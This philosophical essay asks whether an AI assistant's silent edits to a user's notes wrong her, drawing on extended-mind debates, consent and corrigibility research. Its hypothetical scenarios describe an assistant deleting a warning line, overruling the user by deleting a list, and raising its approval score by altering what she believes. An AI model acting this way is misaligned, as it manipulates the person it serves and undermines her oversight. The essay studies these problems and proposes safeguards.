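In *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, Weiskopf argues that a person's beliefs adjust to one another when the person learns something, whereas notebook entries stay as they are. In his example, as soon as you hear that a friend has moved to another state, you stop assuming that she still has the same phone number, but her entry in your address book doesn't change.

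He thinks the problem gets worse as a store of records grows. Otto would notice if one line on a page gave the museum's address and another line on the same page stated that it no longer existed. Otto might miss the contradiction if the lines were ten pages apart, and he would be even more likely to miss it in the files on a laptop. But larger stores are more useful, so the records people rely on most are likely to contain the most contradictions.

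Terry Dartnall raises a related worry, that a notebook is too static to be like memory. Clark replies that for years many researchers thought of human thinking as a matter of stored text and rules, and nobody concluded that people had no minds if those researchers were right. This shows that an inert store can be part of a mind. It doesn't quite answer Weiskopf, who could say that the rest of such a mind would still have to keep the store in order, which Otto doesn't do with his notebook.

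An assistant could do this updating. Weiskopf can't object just because software does it, since he says it matters only that the updates happen, not how. An assistant that can read all of Ana's files may be better than she is at making her notes agree with each other. But it can't make them agree with what is in her head unless it finds out what she heard at lunch.

Even the first job is harder than it sounds. Suppose one note says that the contractor is "reliable, fair prices" and a later one says he "overcharged us in March". Someone who knew both things would conclude that his prices used to be fair. Weiskopf similarly points out that a person who hears that the museum is gone may still believe that it *was* on 53rd Street. If an assistant deleted one of the two notes to remove the conflict, it would make Ana's notes consistent but less accurate.

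It also matters who does the updating. An encyclopedia's editors can keep its articles consistent without making its readers' beliefs any better integrated. If the assistant tidies Ana's notes by its own standards, using information she has never seen, her notes become more like the encyclopedia. Adams and Maher suggest that cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its symbols, which involves a kind of self-criticism. Ana and her notes might pass this test when she notices a conflict and corrects it, but she hasn't criticized anything if the assistant corrects it without telling her.

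So the assistant meets Weiskopf's objection only to the extent that it carries what Ana has learned into her notes. When it makes other updates, the updating happens outside her, and the notes become a well-kept reference work about her life. If an assistant properly recorded what she learned, there would be a much stronger case for counting her notes as beliefs than there is for Otto's notebook, and it would be harder to treat later tampering with them as merely a change to files.

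Defenders could also give up on extended beliefs and still say that minds extend. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, reports that the philosopher S. Orestis Palermos is willing to grant that Otto's entries are too static to be beliefs. Palermos argues that Otto's mind extends anyway, because the whole process of storing and retrieving information runs through the notebook.

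On this position, deleting the line about March cuts short a process of remembering that began when Ana wrote the line and would have ended when she read it, rather than removing a belief. But by Palermos's test, an object belongs to the process if it and the person keep affecting each other during the task, and at two in the morning Ana isn't doing any task. Calling this continuous interaction is a stretch, even if one answers that remembering can have long pauses, just as a game of chess by post continues while both players are asleep. His position fits an edit made while Ana is working through her notes much better than one made overnight.

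Capriati thinks Palermos treats records and thoughts as too similar. Capriati imagines someone on a mountain after dark, with a hazy memory of the way down and a phone that has recorded every step. The recorded route is more useful than the memory, but he thinks we value our thoughts for something other than their usefulness. The example shows that a record can be more important to a person than a memory without being part of her mind.

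### Records that others can reach

Much of Kim Sterelny's objection about shared space, mentioned earlier in connection with forged entries, holds whether or not the notes are part of the mind.

Sterelny starts with perception. A cat crossing a lawn may stop and look hard even when the way seems clear, because other animals gain by hiding from it or fooling it. People have more elaborate defences, such as checking whether a story is consistent. Signals within a single body need much less checking. When we doubt our memories, it is usually because we think we have forgotten something, and rarely because we suspect that somebody planted them. Sterelny concludes that notebooks and similar tools don't lighten the brain's work, because using them well takes extra thought, some of it to guard against deception.

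Clark accepts that people can be tricked, but says they often don't guard against it. Viewers of a short film can miss large changes to the scene while they attend to something else, and stage magicians rely on this. He thinks we normally treat the scene in front of us as a reliable store because tricks are rare enough to make the risk worthwhile. So he judges an outside store by how carefully its owner guards it.

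If Clark is right, the entries that most plausibly count as part of Ana's mind are the ones she checks least. A silent edit is therefore most likely to go unnoticed where, on his view, it would change part of her mind. She could start checking those entries, but then she would have to think about every appointment twice, and the calendar would save her much less effort.

Someone who accepts the scaffolding view can agree that she needs defences, since a false entry misleads her just as badly if her notes are only tools. Being careful won't fully protect her, because many people in the Waterloo experiments accepted an added word even after a warning.

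### What each view says about a silent edit

If the extended-mind thesis is false, then on the scaffolding view the assistant changed only Ana's surroundings on the night of the edits, not her mind. Those surroundings can change her later through what she reads, what she fails to find and what she does as a result. She believes "4 pm" only after she reads it, and the missing line costs her nothing until she hires the contractor without haggling. The assistant is still the cause of both the belief and the cost.

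The table compares the views on the deleted line about the contractor. It assumes that Ana no longer remembers the overcharging herself.

| View | What the line was | When the deletion affects her mind | If she never needs the note again | If the assistant restores the line before she looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended belief | One of her beliefs | That night | She has still lost a belief | She lacked the belief for a few hours |
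| Extended remembering without extended belief (Palermos) | Part of how she remembers | That night, if remembering can continue while she sleeps | She has lost a way of remembering | The process had a gap, which may not matter |
| Scaffolding | A tool | When she decides without it | Never | Never |
| Only occurrent states (Gertler) | A source of thoughts, like a memory in her head | When it affects her conscious thoughts | Never | Never |

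The most obvious difference is when the edit affects Ana. A defender of extended belief would say that at midnight, before the edit, she knew the contractor had overcharged her. On the scaffolding view, she only had a record of it, so the deletion took no knowledge away from her. It affects her in October, when she opens the note and doesn't learn about the overcharge, as she otherwise would have.

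The scaffolding view still allows that Ana was worse off in one respect as soon as the assistant made the edit, because her belief that her note covered everything important about the contractor became false overnight. In the same way, if her house burned down while she was abroad, her belief that it was still standing would become false without any change in her mind.

On both views, an edit to one of the hundreds of notes Ana has forgotten leaves her beliefs unchanged. The views differ on notes that she never consults but would have consulted if she had needed them. If the contractor retires the day after the merge, for example, she never has a reason to open his note again. On the extended view, she lost a belief that she would never have used, much as a person can forget the phone number of a shop that has since closed. On the scaffolding view, the edit never affected her mind.

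They also disagree about edits that are later reversed. Suppose the assistant deletes the line at two in the morning and restores it from a backup at five. A defender who doesn't want to say that Ana's beliefs changed twice that night may get help from Gertler's case in which someone replaces Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the museum's address as 51st Street. Gertler says the copy is there too briefly for its contents to become Otto's beliefs, even if he consults it during that hour.

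But the copy is a new object that Otto has never relied on, while the assistant changed a note in an app that Ana has trusted for years. It is also easier to lose a belief quickly than to gain one quickly. Between two and five, Ana could not have found the overcharging in her notes or remembered it. If a friend had woken her at three and asked about the contractor, she would have checked the note and recommended him. On both views, the deletion would then have affected what she thought.

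If nobody wakes her, those three hours never affect what she reads, misses or does. On the extended view, she is like a patient whose surgeon disconnects a memory during the night and reconnects it before morning. On the scaffolding view, it is as if someone borrowed a book from her shelf and put it back.

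## Is a silent edit a wrong against the person or against property?

Borrowing Ana's book without asking and returning it before morning would be a small wrong against her property. A surgeon who disconnected part of her memory for the same few hours would do a much worse wrong, and do it to Ana herself. If her notes are part of her mind, the assistant's edits may be more like the surgery.

A post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) considers a virus that erases someone's data. Most people would call this an offence against property, because data is something a person can part with, but to the author it feels like a personal assault. Warburton's *Why does mobile theft feel so personal* reports Chalmers's view that phone crime is "more akin to assault" if the extended-mind thesis is true. The feeling alone is weak evidence that the wrong is against the person, because people often feel violated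 after a burglary too, without concluding that the stolen items were part of them.

### The argument for extended assault

Carter and Palermos (2016), in *Is having your computer compromised a personal assault?*, give an argument for taking the feeling literally. It has two premises:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
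2. Devices can partly make up a person's mental faculties, as long as they are integrated into her cognitive system in the right way.

They conclude that intentionally compromising an integrated device plausibly counts as personal assault.

Carter and Palermos offer the first premise as a definition and support it with a British precedent, *Chan Fook*, in which the judge said that bodily injury can include injury to "those parts of his body responsible for his mental and other faculties". They point out that this identifies the parts by what they do. But the wording is still limited to "parts of his body", and a notes app isn't part of anyone's body. Carter and Palermos expect the objection that lawyers who wrote like this never imagined a person having any other parts, and answer that philosophy of mind and everyday technology have since moved on.

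Their most persuasive example is the artist Neil Harbisson, who has seen only in monochrome since birth. A device attached to his skull, the "eyeborg", turns colours into sounds, and the British passport agency let him wear it in his photograph because he argued that it was part of his body. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the officers had damaged the device and scrambled the colours he hears, without otherwise hurting him. It would be odd to treat this as merely damaging his equipment. But Harbisson wears the eyeborg all day and perceives the world through it, whereas Ana's notes sit on a company's server and she opens them now and then.

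The second premise is supposed to deal with differences like this. Carter and Palermos rely on Palermos's test, which requires the person and the device to keep affecting each other during the task. They say this rules out shopping lists and phone numbers stored on a SIM card, because the owner only looks things up. Even Otto qualifies only if we imagine him constantly leafing back and forth through his notebook and adding to it.

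They illustrate the requirement with a hacker whose malware disables two people's laptops. One laptop is new. The owner of the other has spent years arranging its folders, shortcuts and notifications to suit the way he works. In their view, the hacker has damaged the first person's property but assaulted the second person.

Ana's arrangement of folders resembles the second laptop, while the line "overcharged us in March" is more like an item on a shopping list. Under this argument, the position of her project folder may therefore have more protection than the line about the contractor, even though losing the line could easily harm her more. Even if the requirement correctly identifies what belongs to a person's mind, it seems a poor guide to how much an edit matters.

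The first premise also requires intentional harm. The hacker meant to do damage, but nobody meant to hurt Ana. Moving her meeting to the correct time didn't harm her, and if the assistant dropped the line about overcharging to keep the merged note short, it acted more like a careless secretary throwing out the wrong piece of paper. The harm would be intentional if the contractor had paid the assistant's maker to remove complaints about him.

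### Backups, pain and harm that nobody notices

An obvious reply is that a person can replace a laptop and restore its contents, but can't do the same with a brain. Carter and Palermos answer that if being replaceable made the difference, then once bionic arms worked as well as natural ones, injuring someone's arm so badly that she might lose it would count only as damage to property. They add that future devices may adapt to their users in ways no backup captures, so that users would need something like physiotherapy to get used to a replacement.

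They concede that most people today can restore a laptop within hours. But they say this only moves the problem online, because the backup is then what a person can't do without. Ana's notes are already online, and the assistant can edit them there.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) accepts much of a philosophical case against treating brains and tools alike, but doubts that the case should rest so heavily on whether something can be replaced. Silent edits give another reason for doubt. Someone whose laptop dies knows that she needs her backup, but Ana may have a perfect copy of the old note and never open it because she doesn't know that anything is missing.

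Another objection is that assault normally hurts, and Ana felt nothing. Carter and Palermos reply in a footnote that pain is typical of assault but not essential to it, since sexual crimes against unconscious victims are clearly assault. Their reply shows that an act can gravely wrong a victim who never feels it or learns of it, but they still need their second premise to show that Ana's notes are protected in the way her body is.

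They say that extended assault deserves serious consideration, but they don't recommend that courts adopt it now. They think the case is strongest for people with dementia or brain damage who use phones and social media accounts in place of memory. Such a person could find it much harder than Ana would to recover from a missing line.

### Does the word "assault" add anything?

Ruiz Rivera (2026) rejects the proposal in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, arguing, among other things, that Carter and Palermos's account of extended cognition counts too much as part of the mind and conflicts with the common assumption that some cognitive processes happen entirely in the brain.

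The ethical criticism matters more here because it applies even if minds do extend. Ruiz Rivera argues that extended assault may just be a matter of terminology. If we call a device part of a person, we will call damaging it damage to a person, but we have learned nothing new about how bad it is. If the claim is meant to be more than that, it assumes that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage does, which Ruiz Rivera thinks is mistaken.

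Shoving someone in a queue can be assault, while burning a novelist's only manuscript is damage to property, but most novelists would rather be shoved than lose the manuscript. So classifying the assistant's edit as a wrong against the person or against property isn't enough to tell us how badly it treated Ana.

But the categories differ in more than seriousness. A person can sell her notebook and the buyer may then do what he likes with it, but nobody can buy the right to rearrange her memories in the same way. If someone breaks her lamp, he can usually put things right by paying for a new one, but if he hits her, paying the doctor's bill isn't enough. The category an edit falls into could therefore affect who may permit it and what Ana can ask for afterwards, even if it doesn't make the edit any worse.

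Ruiz Rivera also argues that the extended-mind framework isn't a reliable basis for legal protections. Current law mostly doesn't address the issue. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos says that people would normally see malware on a laptop as damage to property. Many countries also have specific computer offences. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for example, requires member countries to criminalize intentionally altering or deleting computer data "without right". Ana gave the assistant access to her files, so it isn't clear that such an offence would cover what it did.

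Chatterjee (2026) argues in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* that the law should treat unlawful interference with objects that extend a person's mind as a bodily violation, akin to battery or false imprisonment. Palermos admits that such a change would be highly contentious, and that it is hard to decide which devices count. A court hearing Ana's case would have to decide whether one line in one note was functioning as part of her mind on a particular night. Much of the evidence would be about what she would have done if she had read that line.

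### Ethical parity

Neil Levy's ethical parity principle concerns how bad an alteration is and doesn't depend on the definition of assault. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy argues that if minds extend beyond the brain, interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. He was mainly interested in brain stimulation and drugs.

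Heinrichs (2017) sets out Levy's two versions of the ethical parity principle in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*. According to the strong version, altering the external things a person thinks with is ethically on a par with altering her brain, other things being equal, because the mind extends into the environment. The weak version, which doesn't require extended minds, puts the two on a par only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes in the environment.

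Heinrichs points out that the strong version leaves out a premise, that everything that contributes to a mind has the same moral value. Without it, damaging Otto's notebook could be less serious than damaging his brain, even if the notebook is part of his mind. The premise is doubtful even for memories stored in the brain, since forgetting the phone number of a closed shop is less serious than forgetting one's children. Heinrichs asks whether taking away Otto's notebook would be as bad as destroying the part of his brain he needs to remember to use it. One difference is that Otto could buy another notebook, but with the brain damage he might no longer know to open it.

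We could also satisfy parity by becoming either stricter about editing people's notes or more relaxed about altering their brains. Levy used it to question a special worry about brains, so we shouldn't assume that it must raise the status of notebooks.

The weak version is more useful in Ana's case because we can consider the reasons one by one. Brain surgery is dangerous and often can't be undone, but neither is normally true of editing a note. A surgeon who removed Ana's memory of the overcharging would also wrong her, partly because she would act differently without knowing why, and partly because nobody had asked her. Both of these reasons apply to deleting the line. Neither requires the line to be part of her mind, so someone who accepts the scaffolding view can use them too.

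### A right to mental integrity

Several human rights documents already protect mental integrity without defining it. Article 3 of the European Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for a person's "physical and mental integrity". In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) find general agreement that the right protects people from at least some kinds of nonconsensual interference with their minds. Most defenders of the right have focused on brain technology and assumed that the mind is in the brain.

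Tesink and colleagues ask what would follow if minds extended beyond the brain, without arguing that they do. Suppose Otto mentions that he wants to visit the museum, and someone tears the page with its address out of his notebook. If the page is part of his memory, tearing it out could infringe his right to mental integrity, just as chemically altering Inga's brain could infringe hers.

This fits editing better than assault does, because an interference doesn't have to cause damage. But the definitions that Tesink and colleagues collect differ in how they would treat an accurate edit. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno are concerned with unauthorized changes that may harm the person directly, so Ana's corrected meeting time would presumably be fine. Andrea Lavazza's definition requires valid consent for any change to a person's mental states, harmful or not. Elizabeth Shaw suggests that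 intentionally changing someone's mental states through non-rational means can infringe the right. A silent edit gives Ana no reasons, so even a correct one might infringe it.

Shaw mentions intention, and if the right covers only intended changes to a person's mind, then, oddly, the helpful edit is more likely to count as an infringement than the harmful one. The assistant changed the meeting time so that Ana would turn up at four, which is close to intending to change what she believes. It dropped the line about the contractor only to shorten a note.

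Palermos goes further in his 2025 book *Cyborg Rights*, which Capriati reviews. In the 2016 article, he and Carter said their argument needed only extended faculties, not extended persons. In the book, he argues that devices that extend minds also extend persons, so intentionally damaging them is assault. He also argues that outsiders with access to these devices could manipulate the detailed contents of people's minds. He uses "mental data" only for data that is dynamic and integrated with other information, which would probably exclude Ana's oldest notes.

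Capriati objects to putting this in the same category as torture, which also manipulates a person's mind. He asks whether we are prepared to attach the same legal consequences to both. Palermos could answer that the same right can cover very unequal wrongs. Taking a drop of someone's blood and amputating her leg both infringe her bodily integrity if done without her permission, but no sensible court would punish them equally.

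The right might still cover too much. Tesink and colleagues point out that prison separates people from their phones and familiar surroundings, so on the extended-mind thesis, it could infringe mental integrity just as altering a prisoner's brain does. Unless we think all imprisonment is wrong for this reason, we have to accept that some infringements are justified. So even if we showed that an edit infringed Ana's mental integrity, we would still have to show that the infringement was unjustified before concluding that the assistant shouldn't have made the edit.

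### Which wrong fits Ana's three edits?

The choice between person and property leaves out the most familiar ways of wronging someone. If a friend lies to Ana, breaks a promise to her or manipulates her, he wrongs her and not her property, even though he hasn't touched her body or altered anything that stores her memories.

Updating the meeting time probably isn't a wrong of any kind. The new time is correct and helps her, and she had asked the assistant to keep the calendar up to date. She might reasonably complain that nobody told her about the change, especially if she would have asked the organizer to move the meeting back, but that complaint is about the lack of notice, not the edit itself.

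The merged note misleads Ana because it looks complete and isn't. But if deception requires an intention to make someone believe something false, shortening a note isn't deception. It is better described as a breach of trust, because Ana trusted the assistant with her notes so that she could go on using them, and it threw away a warning she had left for herself. A human secretary who did this would owe her an apology even if he had meant well. With software, she could fairly complain to the company that built it.

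If the contractor had paid for the deletion, it would be both deception and manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what would make it manipulation. In a talk on the parity principle, Levy argues that the means of changing a person's mind don't matter morally, only how the change affects the person. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel reply that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and leave her with mental states that she controls less and that reflect less of who she is.

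The deleted line seems to support Bublitz and Merkel. If the assistant had told Ana that the overcharging wasn't worth remembering, she could have disagreed. Deleting the line produced the same result without giving her that chance. But Levy could count the lost chance among the effects on her, and then the two sides might agree about this edit.

The archived folder is the hardest case to call a wrong against property, because every file in it is intact. Moving it was a breach of trust only if Ana still owed the client a report, since only then was the assistant careless with something she had trusted it to look after. Carter and Palermos might call the move an attack on how she had arranged her tools for thinking, but it wouldn't meet their definition of assault, because the assistant didn't intend to harm her.

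### Did Ana consent?

Ana can permit an edit without accepting the information it contains, so consent is easier to give than prior endorsement. She can also give general permission without approving each change, but that permission has limits. If she asks a cleaner to tidy her study, she has agreed to have her papers stacked and perhaps yesterday's newspaper thrown out, but not to have her letters shredded. Similarly, "Tidy up my notes" allows an assistant to fix headings and remove exact duplicates, but it probably doesn't allow the assistant to decide which of her complaints about other people she should keep.

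A company might rely on a clause in its terms of service that lets the assistant "modify content". It might protect the company in court, but it doesn't show that Ana agreed, in any sense that matters morally, to lose that line. People can also normally withdraw consent to an ongoing arrangement when they see how it is going. Ana can't see silent edits, so her original permission continues mainly because she has learned nothing that would make her reconsider it.

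Suppose Ana finds out about the edit the next morning and says she doesn't mind. With property, later approval is often enough. If a neighbour borrows her ladder and she later says it was fine, few people would object. We are stricter about the body. A surgeon who performs an extra operation without asking has still done something wrong, even if the patient is grateful. For the meeting time, Ana's approval may well be enough whichever model applies.

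Her approval counts for less with the merged note, because the edit has damaged her ability to judge it. If she has forgotten the overcharging and sees only the finished note, she is approving only the text in front of her. The assistant would have to show her the missing line before her approval could cover its removal. Even then, she might accept the removal with little scrutiny, as people in the writing study by Röttger and colleagues did with most of the text that AI wrote for them.

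The hardest edits to judge are those that benefit someone who would have refused them. Suppose Ana keeps a list of her worst mistakes at work and rereads it before every presentation. The assistant works out from her messages that the list makes her nervous, and deletes it. Her presentations improve, and she assumes she lost the list.

Carter and Palermos's first premise doesn't apply, because she is better off. But in the same article they describe assault as the use of force on another person without consent, and that description doesn't depend on whether the person benefits. Under Lavazza's definition, the deletion would also violate her mental integrity if the list was part of her mind. Even if it wasn't, the assistant overruled her about how to run her own life and left her with a false belief about where the list had gone. The benefit may make the deletion easier to forgive, but it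 doesn't give the assistant the permission she would have refused.

### Is the extended-mind thesis needed?

Breach of trust, deception and lack of consent explain most of what seems wrong with these edits, and none of them depends on where Ana's mind ends. Heinrichs makes a similar point against an article on brain-computer interfaces for people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. The article used the extended mind to argue that society should provide the devices. Heinrichs replies that the gain in autonomy is reason enough to provide them, and warns against using theories of the mind as "window-dressing" for ethical conclusions that would stand without those theories.

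Some wrongful edits fall outside the thesis. Suppose Ana enters her trains ten minutes early because she is always late, and the assistant corrects the times to match the timetable, so she misses her train. She never believed the earlier times, so the assistant didn't alter a belief stored in the calendar. But it spoiled a plan she had made for herself, and her complaint would be much like her complaint about the contractor.

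The thesis matters more when an edit has no later effects. If the contractor retires before Ana needs his note again, the edit deceives nobody. Tesink and colleagues say that if minds extend, interfering with an external part of a person's mind can infringe her mental integrity even without further mental effects.

Even so, breach of trust explains much of what is wrong in the same case. If Ana asked a friend to look after her diary and he secretly tore out a page, he would betray her even if she never looked for it. If a stranger broke in and tore out the page, he would damage her property and invade her privacy. We can identify both wrongs without saying that the diary held any of her beliefs.

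The thesis seems most useful when someone else owns the system that holds the notes and has made no promise about them. Suppose that Ana's notes are on her employer's system, and the employer openly deletes everything over five years old, as its contract allows. The employer has damaged its own property and deceived nobody. If some of those notes were part of Ana's mind, the employer has still done something to her that she could object to. The scaffolding view also gives her grounds for complaint if she can no longer do her job properly, but only because of those later effects.

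Tesink and colleagues describe a real case with a similar structure. A woman with epilepsy, known as Patient R, had an implant that warned her of seizures, and after several years she felt inseparable from it. When its manufacturer had financial problems, it made her have the implant removed, and she suffered lasting distress. On an ordinary view of the mind, the removal might infringe her mental integrity because it caused that distress. On the extended view, the removal itself took away part of her mind, and the distress made it worse. But her suffering was so severe that we hardly need the extended view to see that something had gone badly wrong.

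*Overcoming Deadlock* (2019) argues that there are ethical as well as scientific reasons to prefer the extended view to the scaffolding view. Ruiz Rivera, writing about assault, concludes that the extended view has no advantage in ethics or law. Ana's case mostly supports Ruiz Rivera, since the extended view makes a clear difference only to unusual edits. Lawmakers could protect people's notes from those edits without first deciding whether the notes are part of anyone's mind.

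A more practical question is how good the assistant's reasons for an edit must be. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that an institution needs much stronger grounds for intervening on a person than for changing a tool. They discuss companies and regulators that restrict long or emotional conversations with chatbots, and note that some people use these conversations to think. They say that anyone who disrupts a system a person is actively reasoning with needs a justification proportionate to what they cut off, even if the system is only scaffolding for that person's thinking. They also ask what process lets the user consent or object.

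Bye and Kuhlmann are concerned with rules imposed on many users at once, and Ana is hardly reasoning actively with a folder she has forgotten. But their standard works well for the three edits. The organizer's message justifies changing the meeting time. To archive the folder, the assistant would need good evidence that the project was finished. Saving a little space in a note doesn't come close to justifying removing a warning that Ana relies on whenever she hires the contractor, and the assistant would at least have to know why she wrote it.

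## Where should an assistant draw the boundary of the person it serves?

To justify its edits to Ana, an assistant would need some picture of her as well as of her files, including what she knows, what she asked for, and whether a change in her opinion came from her or from something the assistant did. This matters especially for one approach to AI safety, which defines an AI system's whole goal by reference to a particular human.

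### Pointing at a person instead of listing values

People often describe aligning an AI system as giving it the right values, which is hard partly because nobody can write down everything people care about. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, instead propose designing a system whose overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. A principal is the person whose wishes an AI system should serve. If Ana is the principal, the system doesn't need a list of her values, because she can tell it what to do and correct it when it goes wrong.

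Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues that corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property that produces obedience, caution, transparency and a willingness to be shut down. He thinks it is a better target than human values, and that existing training methods could get fairly close to it in familiar settings. He doesn't think this makes the project safe. He would prefer the world to stop developing more capable systems for now, and he warns that a bad principal could very easily misuse a corrigible system.

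On this approach, Ana's assistant doesn't need its own theory of what makes a good contractor, but it does need to know what counts as Ana. It receives only typed messages, clicks, files and calendar entries, and it has to treat some of these as expressions of what she wants. Ana is also a physical part of the world the assistant acts in. What she approves of depends on what she has read and what she remembers, and the assistant can change both.

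A heating system has a similar weakness, because it can reach its target reading by warming the room or by warming only the thermometer. This rarely causes trouble, since a boiler has no direct access to the thermometer. But an assistant that aims for Ana's approval can get it by doing good work or, because it has access to her notes, by changing what she knows when she judges the work.

Harms considers manipulation the hard part of corrigibility. He tried to define corrigibility mathematically, but later added a note that the attempt had "failed catastrophically". So his proposal currently relies on an intuitive idea of manipulation, without a precise account of which changes to a principal count as manipulating her.

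### How deleting a line can raise a score

Here is an invented example with made-up numbers. The assistant has booked the contractor, and its designers score it from 0 to 1 according to how much Ana approves of the booking. She will look at her note on him before she decides whether to keep it. If the line "overcharged us in March" is still there, her approval will be 0.6, because he does good work but she would have liked someone to haggle. If the assistant has silently dropped the line, her approval will be 0.9. The edit affects the score through a chain of causes:

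assistant's action → notes → belief → choice → approval

The assistant could also change Ana's belief more directly, by sending her a one-sided message praising the contractor without editing her notes. Suppose this too would raise her approval to 0.9.

Designers worried about manipulation might subtract 0.5 for direct persuasion. The message then scores 0.4, which is worse than leaving everything alone. But deleting the line still scores 0.9, because that isn't direct persuasion. The penalty discourages the assistant from changing Ana's beliefs directly, but not from changing them by editing her notes.

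They could instead subtract 0.5 for any change to her notes or calendar. Deletion now scores 0.4, so the assistant leaves the line alone. But Ana has also asked it to update her calendar whenever an organizer moves a meeting. She would give it 0.8 for making Thursday's update and 0.6 for leaving the old time. With the penalty, the update scores 0.3, so the assistant leaves the old time and Ana turns up an hour early.

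A third option is to subtract 0.5 for unauthorized changes to what Ana will believe, however they come about. This penalty protects her beliefs directly and gives the right answer in all of these cases.

| What the assistant loses 0.5 for | Leave the line | Delete the line | Send the one-sided message | Leave the old meeting time | Make the requested update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
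| Direct persuasion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Any change to her notes or calendar | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unauthorized changes to what she will believe | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose the line would have made Ana furious, so her approval would be only 0.2 if it stayed. Deleting it would score 0.4 even after the penalty, so the assistant would delete it. A fixed penalty therefore works worst when the line would lower her approval the most.

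One answer is to rank the goals so that no amount of approval can outweigh a more important goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does something like this. It gives an agent separate goals for deference, preserving access to its off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, and sets their weights far enough apart to put them in a strict order. If truthfulness ranked above the task, the assistant could never gain by deceiving Ana. But someone would still have to decide whether dropping a true line from her notes is untruthful when every remaining sentence is true.

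### Taking away the reason to edit

Designers could stop the assistant from gaining anything by changing Ana's beliefs, instead of penalizing it for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They suggest a person's political beliefs as a possible example. Ana's opinion of the contractor is delicate too, since the designers can hardly specify what she ought to think of him, and the assistant can easily change her opinion.

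They represent the situation as a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Their method removes the path through the delicate thing during training by scoring each action as though that thing were in the state it would have been in under some default action.

In the invented example, the default is to leave the note alone, so Ana believes the contractor overcharged her. To score the deletion, we hold that belief fixed and estimate how much she would approve of the booking. This gives 0.6, the same score as leaving the line in. The extra 0.3 that deletion earned before came entirely from changing her belief, so it no longer counts. If the line would have made her furious, both options would score 0.2, and we still wouldn't need a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from deleting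 it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Going the long way earns 1 point. A shorter path would earn 10, but a man is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent trained with their method goes the long way, because its training scores the short path as if he were still in the way. But if he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

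They think this flexibility is often desirable, but it would be less welcome in Ana's assistant. If a software fault deleted the line about the contractor, the assistant could book him and get the 0.9. It would gain nothing by telling her that the line was missing, because the method doesn't reward it for improving her beliefs either.

The method also allows accidental damage. When the assistant originally merged Ana's notes on the contractor, it dropped the line to save space, not to win her approval. Suppose a shorter note is worth an extra 0.01. With her belief held fixed, deleting the line scores 0.61 and leaving it scores 0.60, so the assistant deletes it. The penalty on unauthorized changes to her beliefs would have prevented this by lowering the score for deletion to 0.41.

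Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically about the many things that influence their beliefs. Ana's notes are much less stable, since one careless cut can remove the only record of something.

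Their simulation of a content recommender shows what can happen without stability. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Training the recommender without an incentive to shape users' tastes slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Tastes drifted a little even when the recommendations were random.

The method can also remove the assistant's reason to make useful edits. Ana benefits from the calendar update because it leads her to believe that the meeting is at four. If the designers treated all her beliefs as delicate, the update would score 0.6, no better than leaving the old time. To avoid this, they would have to treat her opinions of people as delicate but not her beliefs about meeting times, or reward the assistant directly for keeping the calendar correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what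 to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

### Does the assistant need to know where Ana's mind ends?

A major advantage of the penalty on unauthorized changes to belief is that the designers don't have to choose between the extended-mind thesis and the scaffolding view. Deleting the line changes what Ana will believe when she judges the booking, whether the line was part of her mind or only a tool.

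But the penalty depends on a forecast, which may be wrong. If the assistant predicts that Ana will never open the note again, it can delete the line without penalty. To avoid this, the designers could protect what she would believe if the subject came up and she could look in her notes. This would protect entries that roughly meet the conditions of availability, constancy and automatic endorsement.

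Even a designer who thinks Clark and Chalmers were wrong about Otto could use their conditions to help identify which records will shape a person's beliefs, even if those records aren't beliefs themselves.

The two views of the mind still differ about edits that never affect anything Ana reads or does. Someone who thinks such edits are done to Ana herself could add a small penalty for every unrequested change to a store. Someone who regards her notes as tools could accept the same penalty in case the forecast is wrong. The assistant could follow this rule without knowing which of them was right.

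### What the assistant would have to know

To apply the penalty, the assistant must predict what Ana will believe with the edit and without it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe, which is an obstacle to their method. They also point out that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify the effect they need to measure, though designers can calculate it in a simulation or estimate it with further assumptions. Ana can't read both versions of her note with fresh eyes, so the assistant would need a model of her to make the prediction.

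A good model of Ana would include which notes she opens, how far down she reads and what she remembers without them. The assistant could learn this only by watching her closely, which she may dislike more than an occasional bad edit. The model would also make manipulation easier, because a system that can predict how a missing line would change Ana's mind can find the line whose removal would change it the most.

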